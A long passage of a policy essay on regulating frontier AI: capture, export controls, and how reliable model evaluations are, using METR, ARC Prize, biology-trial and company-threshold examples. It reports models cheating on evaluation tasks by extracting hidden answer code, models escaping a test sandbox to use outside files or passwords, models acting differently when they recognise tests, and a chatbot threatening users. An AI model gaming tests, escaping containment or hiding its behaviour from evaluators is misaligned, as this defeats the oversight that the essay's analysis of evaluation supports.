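Officials used that freedom in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials cited national security. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

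The Cato Institute argues that the government gave little or no justification for its action against Anthropic. It complains that no statute or published criteria define which models the executive may block. The executive also does not have to publish its reasons, so a company has nothing to challenge. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". An official could call almost any disagreement a failure to cooperate.

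MetLife was in a much stronger position than a company challenging an export-control decision would be, because a judge could hold the Financial Stability Oversight Council to its own published guidance. The export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary court review that MetLife used, although a company could still argue that a decision violated the Constitution.

Officials had wide discretion over the June restrictions because they used a law that Congress had written for other purposes, which did not specify which test results should lead to a ban. Sceptics attribute this kind of discretion to poorly defined harms, but the restrictions arose from fears about cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A cyberattack is much easier to define and test for than gradual disempowerment. Even a precise definition of harm limits officials only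 if the law requires them to use it.

The Joint Commitment has a similar gap. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute welcomes the four duties but asks who decides whether a company's controls are "robust" and what penalty follows if they are not. The Federal Trade Commission might punish companies for breaking public promises, but nobody has said whether passing an audit would protect them. If an auditor found that 3 of a company's 200 controls had failed, one official could treat this as a minor problem to repair and another as grounds for blocking the company's next model, and the commitment would not show which was right.

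These criticisms support clear legal limits more than leaving AI unregulated. Congress could list the dangerous capabilities and the results that justify a delay, name the responsible agency, and give companies a right of appeal. It had not done so by 2 December 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped his standards body would be operating before the end of the year. Ramzanali and Lenhart still described both that body and mandatory testing before release as ideas under discussion. They favour a new expert agency because FINRA depends on nearly a century of securities law and on the SEC's supervision.

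### How companies can capture tests or profit from inaction

Companies can capture model testing as well as structural rules. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for ratings on their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Evaluators currently need the developer's permission to see each release, and they work under a confidentiality agreement. A developer could respond to a harsh report by refusing access to its next model.

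Nguyen and colleagues would bar industry from funding the writing of standards but let companies pay for shared testing equipment. They would also tie funding to guaranteed access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. They warn that the public won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs and inequality. Whoever chooses a testing body's agenda could therefore leave out structural risks, even if the body reports honestly on every model it examines.

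Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which the company had shared privately with lawmakers, is stronger evidence of attempted capture than any of the public proposals. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, testing and incident reports, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set such a strict standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. The draft went beyond what Anthropic had supported in public, and the company promised to rewrite parts of it. The bill was about testing and did not address who may build AI or at what scale.

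Companies can also profit when governments do nothing. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, describes how Colorado weakened its AI law after apparently more than 150 industry lobbyists worked against it. The state removed a duty of care, a ban on algorithmic discrimination and a requirement to assess an AI system's impact. MacCleery is a long-standing campaigner for consumer protection, and the number of lobbyists doesn't prove that they changed the result. Still, Colorado weakened the law even though discrimination is easier to define and measure than most structural harms. In March 2026 the White House also urged Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. Tran and colleagues suspect that some companies call for "evidence-based policymaking" partly to delay rules, a tactic that critics associate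 with tobacco companies.

A rule's exposure to capture depends more on its design than on whether it is structural. Suppose Congress wants to stop any company from owning more than 30% of the country's advanced computing capacity, and one company owns 32%. That company has a strong incentive to lobby for a limit of 35%, or for a definition that excludes leased chips. Most of the danger of capture comes while Congress is writing the law. Afterwards, officials can check purchase records, leases and electricity use without relying heavily on the company's expertise.

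Companies have less to gain from any one decision about model tests, but many more chances to influence the outcome. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months. Each update needs knowledge that the companies have and officials may lack, so capture through control of information is a constant danger. A fixed limit on ownership is more exposed to lobbying before it passes, but afterwards officials depend less on information that companies control.

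Structural rules are more open to capture and abuse than tests are when they leave the main decision to an official. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill could have this problem. If the new department could refuse a charter because a company was not in the public interest, established companies could lobby against each newcomer, and a president could favour allies. The department would need to publish its criteria, give written reasons for its decisions and allow appeals to an independent court. Even with these safeguards, its vaguest criteria would be the easiest to abuse.

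## How definite the results of frontier model tests are

Testing models seems to leave officials less room for abuse, because a test produces a result that other people can check. Suppose a law delays the release of any model that can break into more than 5 of 50 well-protected test computers without human help. A developer whose model breaks into 8 knows exactly why officials delayed it. The developer can demand a second run, or argue that three of those 8 computers were set up wrongly.

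The case for testing rests on four features of this example: officials examine a named model, follow a procedure they can repeat, get a result the developer can dispute, and compare it with a threshold they set beforehand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the nonprofit research group METR reports its tests, comes close to this standard on everything except the threshold. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so anyone who doubts a figure can recalculate it. It also logs its corrections, including one in March 2026 for a statistical mistake that affected its measurements.

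Even a definite score may leave people unsure what harm the model could do and how to respond. Similarly, a doctor may know that a child's temperature is 38.6°C but be unsure whether the child has an infection and whether to prescribe antibiotics. In tests of AI models, the score itself is sometimes in doubt too.

### One model with three time horizons

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs, so the measure describes how hard the tasks are and not how long the AI works on them. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and mainly involve software. It then has the model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

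chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The choice of 50% reliability greatly affects the measured time horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only about 70 minutes at 80%. An official worried about hacking might care about the 50% horizon, since an attacker can keep trying. A hospital manager deciding what to delegate to a model would want to know its horizon at a reliability well above 80%.

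When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
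| By discarding those attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and tasks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so the resulting interval is very wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

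Each method has a reasonable defence. METR's usual method counts every cheating attempt as a failure, just as a teacher gives no marks to a student caught copying. But this could understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting cheating as a success treats finding the answer key as proof of skill at the task. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

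METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the most capable models of the time and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders could not check it by rerunning METR's test. OpenAI also had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on its confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

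Scores also change when testers change the tasks. After METR (2026) adopted a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models had not changed. If a law had set a limit on time horizons, the new tasks could have moved GPT-5 over it.

### One model with two scores on the same day

A test result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it can carry from one step to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that designs AI benchmarks, showed how much the harness can affect a result.

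ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the aim and plan their moves, and ARC Prize found that people can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for Astra with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra's best score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, which is how OpenAI designed Astra to work.

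The choice of harness affected Astra's scores more than its reasoning effort did. With the OpenAI-style harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including with extra reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it scored lowest at low effort rather than with extra reasoning turned off.

Both scores are correct. The standard harness lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other shows what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, Astra's score was about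 8 times Sol's, not 13 times.

A law restricting any model that scores above 80% would cover Astra with one harness but not the other, so legislators would have to specify the harness as carefully as the threshold. For tests of dangerous abilities, the right harness is usually the one that brings out a model's best performance, because a determined attacker would look for it too. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, though. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that a score of 99.9% makes Astra artificial general intelligence.

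### From a biology test to a laboratory

A score that nobody disputes can still be poor evidence of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about construct validity, which they illustrated with GPT-4's bar exam score, apply here too. A written driving exam accurately measures knowledge of road signs, but an examiner who used it to predict how well people brake on ice would often be wrong, and more questions about road signs wouldn't help.

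Biology has a similar gap between answering questions and doing practical work. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models answer virology questions that include images. The experts who took it averaged 22.1%, while Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted-access model, scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Such scores would be alarming if they predicted what a beginner could do in a laboratory with AI's help.

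Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet and leading AI models with the developers' safety filters off. The other group could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The participants worked alone, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

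The study mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks that model part of the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse. AI often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

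AI may have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and substantial help.

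So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 12%. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

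The trial's age is another limit. The participants used models from mid-2025, and by late 2026 developers had replaced all of those models with much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case for frontier models. Their trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests did not translate directly into laboratory success for beginners in 2025, but it can't establish how large the gap between test scores and laboratory success is now.

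Developers have noticed the same weakness in their own tests. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test that asks a model to design DNA fragments that can evade safety screening. The grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. The test gives an exact score, but Anthropic doubts that it meaningfully predicts success in a laboratory.

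### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

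OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. The evidence was preliminary and came from expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. Even so, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own.

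On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It gave two reasons, the Hugging Face hack and the preliminary evidence about Astra, so the test results alone do not explain the delay.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model may have seen the answers during training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts,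 it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

This is strong evidence, and OpenAI described it in enough detail for specialists to challenge it. But the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, so OpenAI had to decide whether success against a browser and an operating system, together with the test scores, was enough. Another company with the same results might have required success against ten systems.

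Classifying Astra as Critical also didn't determine what OpenAI would do next. OpenAI released the model two days later but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It had judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have stopped the release, which makes its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient harder to dispute than the 91.5% figure.

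### How Anthropic treated two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, while admitting that it was hard to be fully confident. Given this doubt, the company assumed the worse case and applied the corresponding safeguards. It had already treated earlier models this way as a precaution, and Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable.

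For the higher threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on a few experts, who rated Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4. A 3 meant that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant that it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, but a third gave it a 0. The median rating from the biologists was 2, and nobody gave it a 4.

Another exercise, by contrast, suggested that AI can replace at least some scarce expertise. Five biologists with doctorates were each paired with a specialist in using AI, and each pair used a model to plan how crops could resist an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of teams with a plant disease expert from those of teams without one, and the best team without one beat a team with one on every measure. But the model made errors that took considerable expertise to notice,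 and it rarely came up with new ideas.

Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, but it kept the extra restrictions on biology research that it had introduced for an earlier model. This middle course between passing and failing the model may have been sensible given the evidence, and a law that allowed only those two outcomes would have forced a cruder choice.

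A threshold set in advance doesn't always bind the company that set it. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish the best models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but the test's designers could have considered at least the second before they saw the score.

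Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research among the changes since its previous report. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier revision changed a threshold's description from helping moderately resourced teams to the current one, replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called that change a clarification, and it may have been, but a regulator who lets a company both write and interpret the threshold has to take the company's word for this.

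The same difficulty arose in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not reached the higher weapons threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. He disagreed with Anthropic about a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. For that threshold, Anthropic had previously looked for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. The central estimate is below 2, but the range extends well above it, so both a company arguing that the threshold had not been reached and a critic arguing that it had could cite the same measurement.

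Some important decisions don't follow from a test. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he called the delay a precaution and said no incident or substantiated concern had prompted it.

### Why uncertain tests can still be useful

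A supporter of testing can reply that critics know about these problems only because the results were definite enough to examine. METR could find its statistical mistake because it had committed to specific numbers. Readers of The Next Web could learn that two scores came from different harnesses because ARC Prize had labelled both. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen the answers to one test, so it wrote another. Nobody can make similar corrections to the claim that society is "losing control" until someone attaches a measurement to it.

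Repeated tests can also show changes between versions of a model. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to stop a model from reaching anything outside it, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the share of tasks in which a model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the improvement may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

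Even a very uncertain measurement can rule something out. The interval for METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol starts at 5 hours, so a regulator who accepted any of the three methods could conclude that the model can handle tasks longer than ten minutes. The dispute over cheating would make no difference to a safety rule with a threshold of one hour, but it would matter a great deal if the threshold were 50 hours.

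But an uncertain number can be worse than none if people forget the uncertainty. An official who read only the main result of the laboratory trial might cut funding for protection against biological weapons, even though the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. Tests also take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and does not cover every model. When Metavert read METR's page on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, months before Astra's release.

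These weaknesses are a better reason to improve the tests than to abandon them. A law could require testers to publish results from more than one harness, to decide before they start how they will treat cheating, and to report a range instead of a single score. It could also require a company to explain in writing why it set aside a result that reached the company's own threshold.

### What a perfect test would leave out

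Even if testers solved all of these problems and could measure exactly how well a model does the work of a government ministry, the score would not show whether people had lost influence. Suppose two countries adopt the model, and it scores 95% in both. In one, ministers read its advice, reject some of it and could run the ministry without it. In the other, people have lost influence because ministers sign whatever the model recommends and the officials who once knew how to do the work have retired.

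Model tests can also miss power concentration. A model that refuses every request to help with a weapon will do so whether its developer has 5% of the market or 95%. Testers might detect a model with a secret loyalty, but they would find nothing wrong with one that openly obeys a president who is planning a coup.

Good test results could even speed up a structural change. If testers certify that a model almost never makes mistakes, a bank or a court has more reason to let it decide without supervision. Each organisation might be right to trust the model, but society could still end up with few people able to take over those decisions again.

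Model tests supply part of the evidence on structural risks. AI can't replace most officials until it can do most of their work, so gains in capability are an early sign that replacement is becoming possible, but a weak sign of how far it has gone. METR cautions that even an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because its test tasks are much tidier than real work, which often involves other people and has no automatic way to judge success.

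Other kinds of test share the four features that make model testing attractive. Checking whether a benefits office's staff catch planted errors also involves a named office, a repeatable procedure, a result the office can dispute and a pass mark that a legislature can set in advance. An auditor can check a company's share of a country's computing capacity with much the same rigour. If a government tested only models because their results are more definite, it would be choosing which dangers to look for based on the instruments available.

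## How much evidence should come before a rule

In 2025 an international panel of 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for better evidence, it may be too late to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes this warning and summarises how the panel sorted risks by evidence. The evidence is well established for scams, bias and loss of privacy, and unclear but growing for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Market concentration is also on the panel's list of risks, but the summary puts it in neither group.

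### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify restrictions. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describes two ways to ground an estimate. Insurers use a reference class, a set of similar past events, such as crashes involving drivers in the same city. Astronomers can work out the chance of a huge asteroid impact from a model of the physics and counts of smaller impacts. They argue that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class and no precise model, so forecasters have to guess.

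Forecasters' guesses about the risk of human extinction from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

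Someone who always exaggerates the probability of rare disasters could still have an excellent track record, so track records don't show whose forecasts of such disasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse.

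A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies to arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this forecast also lacks a reference class. They argue in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a view about fairness, which better data could not settle.

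The argument is also weaker against some structural risks than against extinction, because those risks have precedents. Economists can study many past monopolies and mergers. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for social disruption. They add that if AI is a normal technology, inequality and concentration of power matter far more than catastrophes. But a permanent loss of human influence has no precedent, and any estimate of its probability would be as much a guess as an estimate for extinction.

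### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is political. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist can accept a law against fraud, but has little reason to accept a ban on publishing AI models. Governments should therefore prefer policies that people with very different values could accept, and that would do no harm if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

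In 2026 they developed this view in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. He thinks AI is abnormal because its risks can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary rules. Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of such rules:

- They are precautionary, restricting an activity because of expected harm rather than demonstrated harm. This is more extraordinary if a milder measure would work.
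- They restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal misuses.
- They bypass normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 arguably had all three. The pause proposed by Sanders and Casar would have the first and perhaps the second, but not the third, because Congress would have to vote for it.

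The second mark works poorly for structural risks, which often have no single culprit. Under it, even a mild limit on how employers replace staff with AI would look extraordinary. It also leaves out private restrictions on freedom. A company that controls most of a country's computing capacity can shut out a competitor as effectively as a government can.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed "backdoors" that would let the government read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows how much harm a precautionary rule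 can do, though it also shows that governments can undo one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that society has sometimes accepted more government power, as when terrorists' use of dynamite led to wider surveillance by the FBI.

They would put resilience first. Governments can pay people to find software flaws, help hospitals and schools test their defences, and screen orders for synthetic biology products. These measures help against attacks with or without AI, so governments can adopt them without first agreeing on how likely AI attacks are. They argue that restricting access to powerful models would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. They admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, while a president acting alone can restrict a company.

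For structural risks, their earlier essay recommends supporting a free press, fair labour markets and competition between AI developers. Ministries could also keep enough trained staff to operate without AI. But resilience depends on capable people and institutions, and gradual disempowerment would weaken both.

### What a high standard of evidence misses

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so officials who demand too much of it will systematically neglect some risks. One reason for the skew is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Another reason is that some effects, including most structural harms, are hard to study in a laboratory.

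Past success can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost in 1986. Even if every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues also accuse industries of using calls for evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with a similar passage from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a Californian AI bill. They also report that an article calling for high standards of evidence in AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. But similar wording and undisclosed interests do not show that the argument is wrong, since people would also ask for more evidence if a danger were imaginary.

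Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

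The paper lists 15 such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, disclose how much computing power they use, commission independent risk assessments and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who report violations. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, though California has since passed SB 53.

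Without such duties, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a faulty design could help someone sue the company. They propose letting courts compare a defendant's safety records with those of its competitors, so that poor records would become a disadvantage.

Some companies fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two sides mostly agree about disclosure. They disagree about whether governments may restrict AI before the evidence is available.

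However, nearly all 15 rules collect information from developers, whose view of structural harms is limited. The rule that comes closest to covering such harms is a duty to report how people use a model after its release and what effects it has. To learn about structural risks, a government would have to ask the organisations that use AI. Banks, hospitals and ministries could report which decisions they have handed over to AI and whether their staff could go back to making them.

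### How far the tobacco parallel holds

In 1965, critics of the tobacco industry had much stronger evidence than critics of AI now have about gradual disempowerment. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by comparing patients who had the disease with patients who did not, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Doctors could define the disease and count the cases. People who demanded more evidence in 1965 were disputing a harm that scientists had already measured, whereas people who ask for evidence of gradual disempowerment are asking for the first good measurement. AI also has no counterpart to the Surgeon General, and Tran and colleagues note that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus.

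The parallel with tobacco and energy companies is stronger for control of information. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the suppression of independent tobacco research limited consumers' choices and undermined state laws, while energy companies had internal documents about the risks of climate change. AI developers also know things about their unreleased models that outsiders can't check. This history supports disclosure and independent access, but it does not show that a cap or ban is justified.

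Ozone is a closer precedent for regulating before anyone has observed harm. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that early studies of the ozone hole and global warming "involved predicting damage before it was detected". In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Regulators had a specific chemical mechanism, a gas they could measure and other ways to make spray cans. The case suggests that a good causal model can partly replace evidence of harm, but nobody has a model of gradual disempowerment that is nearly as precise.

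Both sides also choose their examples knowing how they turned out. The warnings about tobacco and ozone were right, while the fears about encryption look exaggerated. A fairer test, which neither side offers, would collect many past warnings, judge each by what experts knew at the time, and count how often early rules proved worthwhile.

### Irreversible harm and the worst case

Some legal scholars see the lack of reliable probabilities as a reason to be more cautious. Arbel and colleagues favour a maximin strategy, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. They draw on Cass Sunstein, who would reserve this strategy for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

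Critics say maximin would sacrifice AI's benefits. Arbel and colleagues answer that regulation need not be a ban, and that many of the benefits also bring harms, as when economic growth comes from displacing workers. They add that officials could relax the rules if people needed advanced AI to stop an asteroid or a pandemic. Finally, they argue that a cautious society can still speed up later, whereas extinction is permanent.

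This last argument, from irreversibility, is the most relevant to structural risks. If people can repeal a rule but can't recover lost influence, too much caution is a less serious mistake than too little. The argument is weaker if delay also does permanent harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps find a cure. It fails if the rule creates a protected industry powerful enough to prevent repeal.

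The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), connects irreversibility to the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Kolt nonetheless rejects the usual precautionary principle because it gives too little weight to what is lost by not using a technology. He would keep cost-benefit analysis but give worst-case outcomes more weight. His first practical step is to get regulators better information through government testing, compulsory disclosure and rewards for insiders who reveal dangers. Casper and colleagues propose a similar first step.

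### When to act, monitor or do nothing

A simple calculation can show when gathering information is better than acting at once. Suppose a harm would cost society 1,000 and has probability p. A rule costs 20 and would halve the harm. A government could instead spend 2 on monitoring, which gives warning in time in 60% of the cases where harm is coming, and impose the rule only after a warning. The expected costs are:

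- **Act now:** 20 + 500p
- **Monitor:** 2 + p × (0.6 × 520 + 0.4 × 1,000) = 2 + 712p
- **Do neither:** 1,000p

The 520 is the cost of the rule plus the half of the harm that it doesn't prevent. Monitoring is the cheapest option if p is between about 0.7% and 8.5%. Below that range the government should do neither, and above it the government should act now. If warnings come in time in only 20% of cases, monitoring costs 2 + 904p and the range shrinks to between about 2.1% and 4.5%. If warnings come in time in fewer than about 10% of cases, monitoring is never the cheapest option.

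The forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the probability of extinction, not of this hypothetical harm, but their figures illustrate the effect of wide disagreement about p.

| Probability of harm | Act now | Monitor | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 21.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 35.0 | 23.4 | 30.0 |
| 12% (upper quartile of AI experts) | 80.0 | 87.4 | 120.0 |

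An official who couldn't tell which row was right might still choose monitoring, because it costs at most 7.4 more than the best option in any of the three rows, compared with 18.1 for acting now and 40 for doing neither. But this advantage depends on warnings coming in time. If only 20% do, monitoring costs about 110.5 in the last row, 30.5 more than acting now, and acting now becomes the safer choice.

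The case for waiting therefore depends on how good the indicators are as well as on the probability p. When p is 3%, raising the share of timely warnings from 20% to 60% would save about 5.8, nearly three times the cost of the monitoring.

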